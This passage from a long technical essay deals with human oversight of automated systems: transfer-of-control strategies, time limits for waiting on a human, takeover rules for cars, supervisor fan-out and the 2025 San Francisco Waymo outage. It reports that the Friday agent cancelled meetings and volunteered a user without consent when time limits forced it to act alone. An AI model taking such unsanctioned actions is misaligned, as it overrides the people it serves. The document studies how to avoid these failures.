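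Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, explain that Friday first learned from its user's answers which decisions to make alone and which to hand over. Once it had handed over a decision, it waited indefinitely. People sat in a meeting room while Friday waited for an absent colleague to confirm whether he was coming. The team then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision itself. This worked better on the whole but led to some serious mistakes:

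- Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced a decision.
- It volunteered a user for a presentation he was unwilling to give, again after the time ran out.
- It cancelled a user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from earlier cases.
- It postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Scerri and colleagues attribute these failures to "one-shot" transfers of control, in which the software either decides alone or hands the decision over and waits. The five-minute limit added one more step, but Friday waited equally long for its user whether a mistake would affect a sandwich order or a meeting with the director. It also never postponed the meeting to give the user longer to reply.

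### Strategies for transferring control

The team's remedy was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets out who gets the decision, for how long, and which actions to take to gain time. In their notation, H(5)A means a human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the software agent. H alone means waiting for the human indefinitely, and A alone means the agent decides at once. D is an action that gains time by changing the arrangements around the decision, such as moving a meeting back 15 minutes. HDHA means asking the user, postponing the meeting, asking again and finally leaving the decision to the agent. The sequence stops as soon as whoever has control decides.

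To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each one, meaning its average value over everything that might happen. The calculation uses:

- Q(t), the expected quality of a decision made at time t by whoever has control, allowing for the chance and cost of a mistake;
- p(t), the probability density of an answer at time t;
- W(t), the cost of having had no decision until time t;
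- the cost of any D action and the amount of time it buys.

Without a D action, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀^∞ p(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

For a strategy that gives a human until time T and then lets the agent decide, this becomes

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_A(T) − W(T)] × ∫_T^∞ p(t) dt

The integral up to T covers answers that arrive in time. The remaining term is the value of the agent's own decision at time T, multiplied by the probability that the human hasn't answered by then.

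Friday used a Markov decision process, which is a model of the possible situations, the actions available in each, and their likely results and costs. A computer uses the model to calculate the best action for every situation. Friday's model included the user's location, because users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation but about an hour on a handheld device.

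The calculated value of asking first depended heavily on the user's location. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once was worth 14.8, asking first and then deciding was worth 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely was worth −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding at once (both 14.6), because the user was so unlikely to reply in time.

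Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. After the switch to the new method, Friday never repeated the four serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

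This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one group using its own software, with no controlled comparison. One drawback was that some users arrived a minute or two early for meetings in case Friday classified them as late and postponed the meeting.

No single strategy was best everywhere. Conditions for choosing a speaker at the weekly research meeting varied so little that the team could replace the decision process with three lines of code, which closed the bidding at nearly the same time. A plant could likewise use a fixed time limit for a routine request, as long as the harm caused by waiting and the speed of replies stay much the same.

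### How long should the controller wait?

Suppose the pressure in a nitrifier tube is rising slowly and the controller asks Ann what to do. In this example, with invented numbers, her decision is worth 10 and the controller's own is worth 6. Her answers arrive at random, after 5 minutes on average, which gives a constant answer rate λ of 0.2 per minute. Waiting t minutes reduces the value by 0.05t², because the pressure does more harm the longer it lasts.

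If the controller acts at once, the result is worth 6. If it waits for Ann however long she takes, the average cost of waiting is 2.5, so the result is worth 7.5. A time limit can do better than either:

| Time limit | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None allowed; the controller acts at once | 6.0 |
| 2 minutes | 7.2 |
| 5 minutes | 7.9 |
| 8 minutes | 8.0 |
| 15 minutes | 7.8 |
| No limit; the controller waits for Ann | 7.5 |

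The best limit follows from comparing the gain and the cost of waiting a moment longer. After T minutes, the chance that Ann answers in the next short interval dt is λ dt, and her answer would improve the decision by Q_H − Q_A. The extra waiting costs W′(T) dt, where W′ is the rate at which the cost is rising. Differentiating the formula for EU(T) gives the same comparison:

EU′(T) = e^(−λT) × [λ(Q_H − Q_A) − W′(T)]

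The controller should therefore stop waiting when

W′(T) = λ(Q_H − Q_A)

The system should stop waiting when the marginal harm from waiting, W′(T), equals the answer rate times the gain in quality. Here W′(T) is 0.1T and the product is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so T is 8 minutes. Ann will have answered by then in about 80% of cases.

In this example, any limit between 5 and 15 minutes comes within about 0.2 of the best result, so the exact limit matters far less than a correct estimate of how quickly Ann answers. If she is away from her desk and takes an hour on average, the best limit falls to 40 seconds, and waiting for her indefinitely is worth −350.

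The rule also depends on the harm from delay growing faster as time passes. If each minute of delay does the same harm, the comparison never changes during the wait, so the controller should either act at once or wait for as long as Ann takes. Scerri and colleagues similarly conclude that once the user has control, the agent has no reason to take it back if the rate of harm and the answer rate are both steady.

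A dead pager like NASA's violates the assumption of a steady answer rate. Suppose one page in ten never arrives. The longer Ann stays silent, the more likely it is that her page was lost. That probability rises from 10% to about 35% after eight minutes of silence. Allowing for lost pages shortens the best time limit from eight minutes to about six. Waiting indefinitely becomes the worst choice, because one time in ten the answer never comes and the harm from the delay keeps growing.

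Delaying a decision can be worthwhile even when the delay carries a penalty. Suppose the controller can put the tube in standby after eight minutes, with a penalty of 0.5, and this returns the pressure to where it was when the controller first asked Ann. The controller can then give her another eight minutes to answer before it decides. This raises the expected value from 8.0 to 8.3, although she will need the extra time in only one case in five.

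### Consent, veto and fallback

In many systems, designers set a fixed rule for what happens when a person doesn't answer, rather than having the controller calculate a time limit for each request. The controller can require consent before acting, act unless someone vetoes its proposal, or request approval within a set time and take a safer fallback action if no one answers.

| Design | Notation | If nobody answers | Example at the water plant |
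|---|---|---|---|
| Consent required | H | The controller does not act | Starting a pump after a repair |
| Action unless vetoed | H(T)A | The controller does what it proposed | An extra slough of the membranes |
| Timed request with a fallback | H(T)F | The controller takes a safer action | Putting reverse osmosis in standby when a valve sticks |

Suppose 5% of the controller's proposals are bad, Ann answers 80% of requests in time, and she always recognises a bad proposal. With a veto, 1% of all proposals are bad ones that go ahead because she didn't answer in time. If the controller needs her consent, no bad proposal goes ahead, but 19% of all proposals are good ones still waiting for her. A veto is better if one bad action does less harm than 19 delays, which is plausible for an extra slough that at worst interrupts production, but not for a pump that a colleague may have open.

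A system that acts unless someone vetoes the action treats silence as agreement, even though the person may never have received the notice. The software should therefore ask the person to confirm receipt separately from approving or refusing the action. If no confirmation comes, it should try another person or channel instead of starting the countdown. Silence after a confirmed notice is still weak evidence of agreement if the person is driving or has their hands inside a machine.

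Requiring a person's consent can be dangerous when the answer is late. If a controller needs permission to relieve a rising pressure, the pressure keeps rising until someone answers. For such cases, a designer can add a fallback that protects the plant while leaving the risky action to the operator.

Users may also want different rules at different times. In Electric Elves, users could forbid Friday from acting alone in situations they chose, such as the last five minutes before a meeting.

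### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157 makes the timed request a legal requirement for cars with automated lane keeping. These cars steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, but the version that took effect in January 2023, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h.

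When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand":

1. The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound or a vibration. It also stops any film or other distraction on its built-in screens. It keeps driving and may slow down, but normally does not stop.
2. After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes a vibration.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and brings itself to a halt in the safest place it can reach, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².
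4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car cannot move again without the driver's input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

In the notation above, this is H(10)F, with stopping as the fallback. The 10 seconds are a minimum, so a manufacturer may give the driver longer.

For an event the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. If the car holds a speed of v metres per second for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs

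10v + v²/8 metres

That distance is about 200 metres at 60 km/h and about 520 metres at 130 km/h. Sudden dangers leave no time to request a takeover. After a severe failure, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, it brakes or swerves without first requesting a takeover.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is able to respond before it needs a response. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the previous 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and it must issue a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. NASA's software had no comparable check. It recorded where an engineer had last logged in, but it could not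 detect a dead pager until the engineer failed to respond.

Gripping the wheel ends the takeover request only if the car also detects that the driver's eyes or head are turned towards the road, the mirrors or the task of driving. This guards against handing over control at motorway speed to someone who has just woken up and is not ready to drive.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved broader rules, the first global ones for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object to draft Regulation 185. The draft becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of them object, and it was not yet in force in December 2026 because the six months had not ended.

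The draft gives manufacturers more to prove themselves. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, it relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The drafters also revised the fallback requirements shortly before the vote. One proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer wording is more accurate because stopping in a motorway lane reduces some risks and creates others.

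Regulation 157 may also have changed, because the Council of the EU lists it among the regulations the forum could amend at the same June session. A manufacturer should check the timings above against the latest text.

### When no fallback is safe

A car can usually stop and wait hours for an answer, but an aircraft has to keep flying until somebody or something lands it. The biological processor can stand still only until its bacteria begin to die, so standby only postpones the decision.

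The stopping rule is of limited help here. If the fallback is nearly as bad as continuing, the controller should wait longer for a person, but the harm from waiting may be rising steeply. At some point every remaining option is bad, and the controller can only choose the least harmful. Designers should rank those options in advance, when they have time to think. For the biological processor, a sensible order would be to keep water moving with conventional automation, to run the pumps at fixed settings if that fails, and to stop them only if moving water would do more damage.

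Designers can also keep the machine from depending on a person who may not answer. Regulation 157 lets a driver switch on lane keeping only if the car has confirmed that the driver is belted in and available. A water plant could apply a similar condition to any procedure that only a person can finish safely. The controller should open a line that someone must later close by hand only if an engineer close enough to arrive in time has recently replied.

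Where that is impossible, the machine needs more than one person who can answer, and no single failure should make them all unreachable. NASA's team had two engineers but only one pager, so a dead battery could have made both unreachable.

### AI agents that wait for an answer

Software agents built on language models now face the same choice. Mirsky and colleagues write that such an agent must decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, while allowing for slow replies and actions already under way. They point out that adjustable autonomy researchers have long studied these problems, and recommend transfer-of-control strategies as one way to handle them.

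An AI agent can often also look for the answer itself. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) give the example of a coding agent building a daily sales report that needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The agent can ask its user, search existing records, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

In their model, each failed search makes the next one less promising, because the answer may not be in the records at all. Let p be the probability that the records contain it, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

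pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%, so eventually it is better to ask. Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for the user's reply. If a search succeeds in the meantime, the agent withdraws the question. In simulations where three or four agents shared one person's attention, a policy based on this model had an average cost 18–31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

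The model suits office work but leaves out much of what went wrong at NASA. In the model, every question reaches the user, who eventually becomes available and always answers correctly. The agent also has no fallback, so a task that needs an answer stays unfinished until one arrives, which is acceptable for a sales report but not for a pump that is running dry.

Designers of agent software have proposed several ways to handle unanswered requests. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), each request for human approval has a deadline, and a safe default set by policy applies if nobody answers in time. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific work that never approves a high-risk step automatically, however much freedom the user has given it. The software can also check whether anyone is attending to a paused task. If nobody is, the agent stops spending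 money instead of waiting forever. Stopping is a good fallback here because the agent saves its work before it asks.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that saves a proposed action with all its details, sends it to a person for approval, and lets the agent continue with other tasks in the meantime. When the approval arrives, the action resumes exactly where it stopped.

Running a saved command after a late approval could be dangerous on a physical plant, because conditions may have changed since the command was proposed. If Ann approves a purge three hours after the controller proposed it, Ben may have opened a pipe in the meantime, or the pressure may have returned to normal. Each approval should therefore have an expiry time, and the controller should check the state of the plant and the current locks again before it acts on a late answer.

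## When one person supervises too many controllers

A person may answer a request late because she is away, she is asleep or her pager is dead, or because other controllers' requests are ahead in the queue. Fan-out, the number of controllers one person can supervise at once, depends on neglect time (N), which is how long a controller runs well unattended, and interaction time (I), which is how long one intervention takes.

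Each controller needs the supervisor for I minutes out of every N + I, so it takes up a share I/(N + I) of her time. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (N + I)/I = N/I + 1

In the formula N/I + 1, the 1 is the controller the supervisor is helping now, and N/I is the number of others she can help before the first one needs her again.

During NASA's water test, an engineer checked the plant remotely every six hours. If each check took ten minutes, then by the formula, one engineer could look after 37 such plants. If every check turned up a fault that took two hours to fix, she could look after only four.

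Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy and fan-out as one measure of how much attention it demands. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure fan-out and related it to interaction time and a robot's "activity time". Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, held that how much free time a supervisor has for other robots depends on both the interface and the robot.

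### Why the simple formula is too generous

The formula assumes that controllers need help in a steady rotation and that the supervisor responds immediately. In practice, two controllers may need help at the same time, so one has to wait. The supervisor may also need time to notice a problem or understand it, because she has lost situation awareness, her up-to-date understanding of what each machine is doing.

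Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that a model has to include these delays. If W is the waiting time added to each intervention, the formula becomes

fan-out = N/(I + W) + 1

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation of several identical, independent drones to test how waiting time affects the number of drones one operator can control. Including waiting time cut the predicted number by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. The number fell by 36% even in a highly automated version, where the operator managed by exception and queues should have been rare, because operators needed time to catch up with the situation.

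Small delays can cause drops this large. With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 30 seconds, fan-out is 21. Adding 18 seconds of waiting to each intervention reduces it to about 13, and adding 71 seconds reduces it to 7.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can manage alone and the time a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, but the supervisor acts on her own estimate. In the study, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out. Suppose each controller can run alone for 30 minutes, but Ann trusts it for only 10. If each visit takes 30 seconds, she can supervise 21 controllers, although she could supervise 61 if she relied on their full 30 minutes. If she trusts each one for an hour, she returns half an hour after it needed her.

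The waiting time W also depends on the number of controllers, the number the formula is supposed to predict, because each added controller lengthens the queue for all the others. A designer who measures W with four drones therefore can't use the same value for forty.

### A fleet of 3,000 vehicles

Vehicles in a large fleet usually share a pool of helpers, and each request goes to whoever is free. If a fleet has 3,000 vehicles on the road and 70 helpers on duty, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds, the helpers can answer at most 140 requests a minute.

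On an ordinary day, each vehicle requests help about once an hour. That makes about 50 requests a minute, which keeps 25 helpers busy. The other 45 are free, so almost no vehicle has to wait.

Now suppose something changes across the whole city, and each vehicle needs help after every 10 minutes of running. If every vehicle kept running, they would send 300 requests a minute, more than twice what the helpers can answer. Vehicles stop and wait until the flow of new requests has fallen to 140 a minute. Let D be the time each vehicle then spends stopped per request. Each vehicle asks once every 10 + D minutes, so

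3,000/(10 + D) = 140

D = 3,000/140 − 10 ≈ 11.4 minutes

About 1,600 vehicles (140 × 11.4) are standing still at any moment. Helpers are dealing with 70 of them, and the other 1,530 are in the queue.

The fan-out formula gives the same result. With a neglect time of 10 minutes, each helper can handle 21 vehicles, so all 70 helpers can handle 1,470. Each additional vehicle on the road beyond that limit adds one to the queue.

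| Running time before a vehicle needs help | Requests a minute | Time stopped per request | Vehicles stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 50 | 0.5 minutes | 25 |
| 30 minutes | 98 | 0.5 minutes | 49 |
| 15 minutes | 140 | 6.4 minutes | 900 |
| 10 minutes | 140 | 11.4 minutes | 1,600 |
| 5 minutes | 140 | 16.4 minutes | 2,300 |

The helpers reach their limit when the running time falls to about 21 minutes. Above that, requests can double with hardly any effect on response times, so a manager who watches only response times gets little warning. Below 21 minutes, the queue grows quickly. If vehicles request help at random times, about 1,000 of them will have stopped within ten minutes of the change.

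The example leaves out vehicles that solve their own problem while they wait, which would shorten the queue. It also leaves out stopped vehicles that block others and cause new requests, which would lengthen it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a remote helper and waits for the answer before crossing.

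Waymo (2026) described the power outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual level, and helpers took longer to reply. Some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

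Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the figure in the filing is for stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary congestion and other things unrelated to dark signals.

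According to SFCTA, Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member was on hold for 53 minutes.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, at least three-quarters of the crossings had no long stop. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

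That judgement seems right. The cars asked for help as designed, but the outage caused many of them to ask at once. The fan-out formulas treat controllers as independent, and a pool of helpers large enough for independent requests can be far too small when requests are correlated. Waymo also kept its service running for nearly an hour after the surge began. It told the city's supervisors that it wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

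Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to ask less often. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said the company could now send instructions to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals don't need to contact a helper at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

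Before approving a larger service area for Waymo on 14 August, the California Public Utilities Commission also asked how the company would protect riders during disruptions (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks. The commission's staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review, partly because another agency decides whether the cars can drive safely on public roads.

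### How many helpers serve how many cars

Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026). That is about 43 cars per helper, but the ratio is only a rough guide to workload because the 3,000 includes cars that were parked or charging, and the 70 includes a specialist team that handles collisions and deals with the police.

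The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so the fleet drove about 340 miles for each hour a helper was on duty.

Neither figure shows how close the helpers are to their limit, because that depends on how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often helpers step in. Waymo told the senator in a letter that requests per mile have fallen over time, but it treats the numbers as trade secrets. The February ratio is also out of date because the fleet has grown. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October.

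### Helpers who advise and operators who drive

A helper who advises a car answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether and how to follow the advice. A remote driver controls the car's movement directly. Remote driving reduces fan-out because the driver has to stay with one vehicle for the whole manoeuvre. In the invented fleet, if each intervention took three minutes of remote driving instead of 30 seconds of advice, the 70 people could handle only 23 requests a minute.

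The companies differ on whether remote staff can drive the vehicle. Aurora (2026) designed its driverless trucks so that nobody can drive them remotely. Waymo's helpers also only advise, with one possible exception. Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but as of February 2026 they had never done this outside training. Tesla lets its operators take direct control as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, they can do so only when the car is stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

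Delay in the connection also matters a great deal when someone is steering remotely, but little when they are only telling the vehicle whether a road is closed. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Still, a remote driver can sometimes free a vehicle that would otherwise need a tow truck, so a fleet may need a few people who can drive and many who only advise.

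A helper's advice can still cause harm, even though Waymo says in its letter that its cars can reject suggestions. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a helper and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

### Fewer requests through wider autonomy

A company can shorten the queue by letting the vehicles make more decisions without help. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to a much larger fleet. Its cars also keep working on the problem after sending a request, and in normal operation they resolve the vast majority of requests before a helper answers.

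If a car stops asking for help at dark traffic signals, nobody will notice the rare junction where it has misread the scene. A company should therefore look at what helpers have changed when cars asked. If they confirmed the car's plan in nearly every case and the few corrections were minor, the car probably doesn't need to ask. If the corrections prevented crashes, the car still needs to ask, even if such corrections were rare.

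Wider autonomy may also raise fan-out less than expected. It usually eliminates the easy requests first, so those that remain take longer. If neglect time and interaction time both double, N/I is unchanged and the same helpers can supervise no more vehicles than before.

When cars improve and ask for help less often, a company may put more of them on the road with the same number of helpers. It then has no more spare capacity than before for a day when unusually many cars need help at once. If anything, the helpers are less prepared, because most of them will have seen fewer unusual situations.

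### Ranking by urgency

When helpers can't answer everyone promptly, software can put the most urgent requests first. This changes which vehicles wait, but it doesn't make the helpers any faster, so about 1,600 vehicles in the invented fleet would still be stopped.

Suppose 5% of requests are urgent because the vehicle is blocking a junction or an ambulance. The helpers can answer 140 requests a minute, and only seven of those will be urgent. If the helpers answer urgent requests first, an urgent stop lasts about half a minute instead of 11.4 minutes, while other stops lengthen by about 35 seconds, to about 12 minutes. Ranking requests this way keeps vehicles from blocking ambulances for long periods and is one of the least disruptive remedies available.

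Ranking requests by urgency works only if the software can identify the urgent ones. A car may not detect that it is blocking a fire engine three vehicles back. Emergency services therefore need a separate way to reach a helper, who can raise the car's priority. Low-ranked vehicles could also wait indefinitely during a long surge unless their priority rises as they wait.

The order also matters when cars block one another. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed this in images of robotaxis during the San Francisco power cut, and pointed out that a company might have to free particular cars first. A system that scores each car separately would not account for this. If one car is blocking four others, helping it may free all five, while helping the car at the back of the line frees none.

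Robot-fleet research offers some evidence on ranking. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied fleets in which a few people help many robots and the robots learn from that help. Their method works as follows:

1. The software gives every robot a priority score and sorts the robots by it.
2. A person who has just begun to help a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people don't keep switching.
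3. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-ranked robot without help.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

The best-known way to score robots before this was to use a single quantity, such as how uncertain the robot was. Hoque and colleagues' own version ranks robots that are stuck first, then those that are uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. They judged the methods by "return on human effort". With M people and N robots, this is

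(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The reward measures how well the robots did their tasks. In simulations with 100 robots, the new ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods it was compared with. A physical experiment involved four robot arms and two remote people.

The result shows that allocation can matter a great deal, but 8.8 is the best case, and part of the gain comes from what the robots learn. During an initial period, the method leaves stuck robots idle because people's time is better spent teaching, which is sensible in a laboratory but unacceptable on a street. The model also assumes all the helpers act the same way, so it leaves out fatigue and differences in skill.

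People may also follow a ranking less effectively than a simulation predicts. In two experiments on supervising several robots, software presented alarms one at a time, either in order of arrival or with the shortest job first. Operators did worse than the models predicted, possibly because people find it harder to switch to a task they haven't chosen.

SFCTA reports that, since the power cut, Waymo has created a triage system for operational problems. Waymo has not shown how the system performs in a surge, and at the March hearing its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic in December.

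### One decision for many vehicles

During a power cut, hundreds of cars may send nearly the same request for help. A supervisor can answer them all at once by marking the affected area and sending every car in it an instruction for how to treat traffic lights that are out.

This addresses the cause of the surge. In the invented fleet, suppose each vehicle needs help every 10 minutes and four-fifths of the requests concern dark signals. If one instruction resolves all of those, each vehicle runs for 50 minutes between requests. Demand falls to about 59 requests a minute, and the 70 helpers can easily keep up. The instruction also releases most of the vehicles already in the queue.

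A mistake in an instruction shared by every car affects all of them at once. During the San Francisco power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. A car that treated the signal there as an ordinary four-way stop might have disobeyed an officer. A shared instruction should therefore let a car request help if it detects something the instruction does not cover.

A fleet-wide instruction affects many cars at once, so the company has to decide who may issue it. An ordinary helper's authorization should cover only the car that asked for help. A change to a whole district is better suited to dual approval, provided the second person is always on duty and can answer within a minute or two. The instruction should expire unless somebody renews it, since cars could otherwise keep ignoring their usual precautions after the power returns. Everyone handling individual requests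 also needs to see the instruction, or a helper might give one car advice that contradicts what the rest of the fleet is doing.

### Spare staff and fewer vehicles

To handle a request every 10 minutes without a queue, the invented fleet would need 143 helpers, about twice its normal number. On an ordinary day, 118 of them would have nothing to do. A company can reduce that cost by giving the extra people other work and calling them in when needed, but they must already be trained. Waymo's helpers need certification for each type of request, so the company can't recruit more during a power cut.

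Some spare capacity is worth keeping even without a crisis. In research that combined an experiment on operator teams with a simulation, teams with spare capacity could outperform teams working at or near their limit.

A company can reduce each helper's workload by running fewer vehicles or by adding staff. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors in real time how busy its helpers are. If the load is too high, it makes fewer cars available, brings in more helpers or transfers work to another centre. Running fewer cars means fewer rides at a time when people may badly need transport.

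This works better when the company acts early. A car that finishes its trip and parks before the surge needs no help, but one already stuck at a junction may need several answers to get home. In the invented fleet, the company should stop accepting new trips when demand approaches 140 requests a minute. If it waited until the queue was visible on the street, it would have to clear more than a thousand cars while new requests kept arriving.

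### Local fallback

A vehicle can also be designed so that it doesn't depend on an answer. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if a helper never replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. This limits the danger when requests pile up in an overloaded control room.

If 1,600 cars all pull over, they need 1,600 places to stop, and their passengers still haven't reached their destinations. A car that stops in its lane may be safe from a collision but still delay an ambulance. A fallback that suits one vehicle therefore has to be checked for what happens when the whole fleet uses it at once. When a traffic signal is out, a car would do better to turn away before the junction than to wait at the front of the line.

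### Habitual approval and lost skill

The calculations so far count answers and assume they are correct. If nearly every request should be approved, a helper may start approving them without looking closely.

Suppose 99 of every 100 requests are safe to approve. A helper who approves everything is right 99% of the time, but if the whole pool did this at 50 requests a minute, it would wrongly approve 30 an hour. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, so a company should measure how often helpers refuse unsafe requests.

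Waymo judges its helpers on both correctness and handling time. It checks samples of their work, and a helper who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained. These safeguards are sensible, although a target for handling time can encourage quick approval. The company's letter gives no error rate. The school bus case shows that a helper can give a wrong answer and the car can fail to catch it, but not whether habit was the reason.

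Operators can also lose skills they rarely use. Someone who handles a hard case once a year may have forgotten how, a risk NASA's researchers recognised when their engineers stopped watching the plant continuously. The 36% drop Cummings and Mitchell measured is evidence of a related effect, in which operators lost track of the current situation while automation handled most of the work, but it doesn't measure how much ability people lose over months. Waymo retrains its helpers every six months, partly with recordings of real events. This matters for its tool for creeping off a fast road, because staff who need it will be relying entirely on what they learned in training.

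The usual reply is that fewer and better-explained requests reduce both problems. If 10 of 1,000 requests should be refused, and the car can safely settle 900 of the others by itself, helpers see 100 requests and should refuse one in ten. Refusal becomes a normal part of the job, and helpers can give each request ten times as much attention. This depends on the car choosing the right 900, because no helper sees a dangerous case that the car settles alone.

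The wording of a request can also help. A helper can easily answer yes to "May I cross?" without looking closely, but has to look at the scene to answer "Is anyone directing traffic at this junction?" The car can then use the answer to decide what to do. Zoox's helpers can see what the car detects and what it plans to do, which gives them something specific to check.

Sending helpers fewer requests does more to reduce habitual approval than to prevent loss of skill, because it also gives them less practice. A company can make up for the lost practice by mixing recorded cases with known answers into the helpers' normal work. Helpers in the invented fleet would have time for these cases, since 45 of the 70 are free at any moment on an ordinary day. The cases would keep rare skills in use and show how often people approve something they should refuse. The software should stop sending recorded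 cases as soon as real requests begin to queue.
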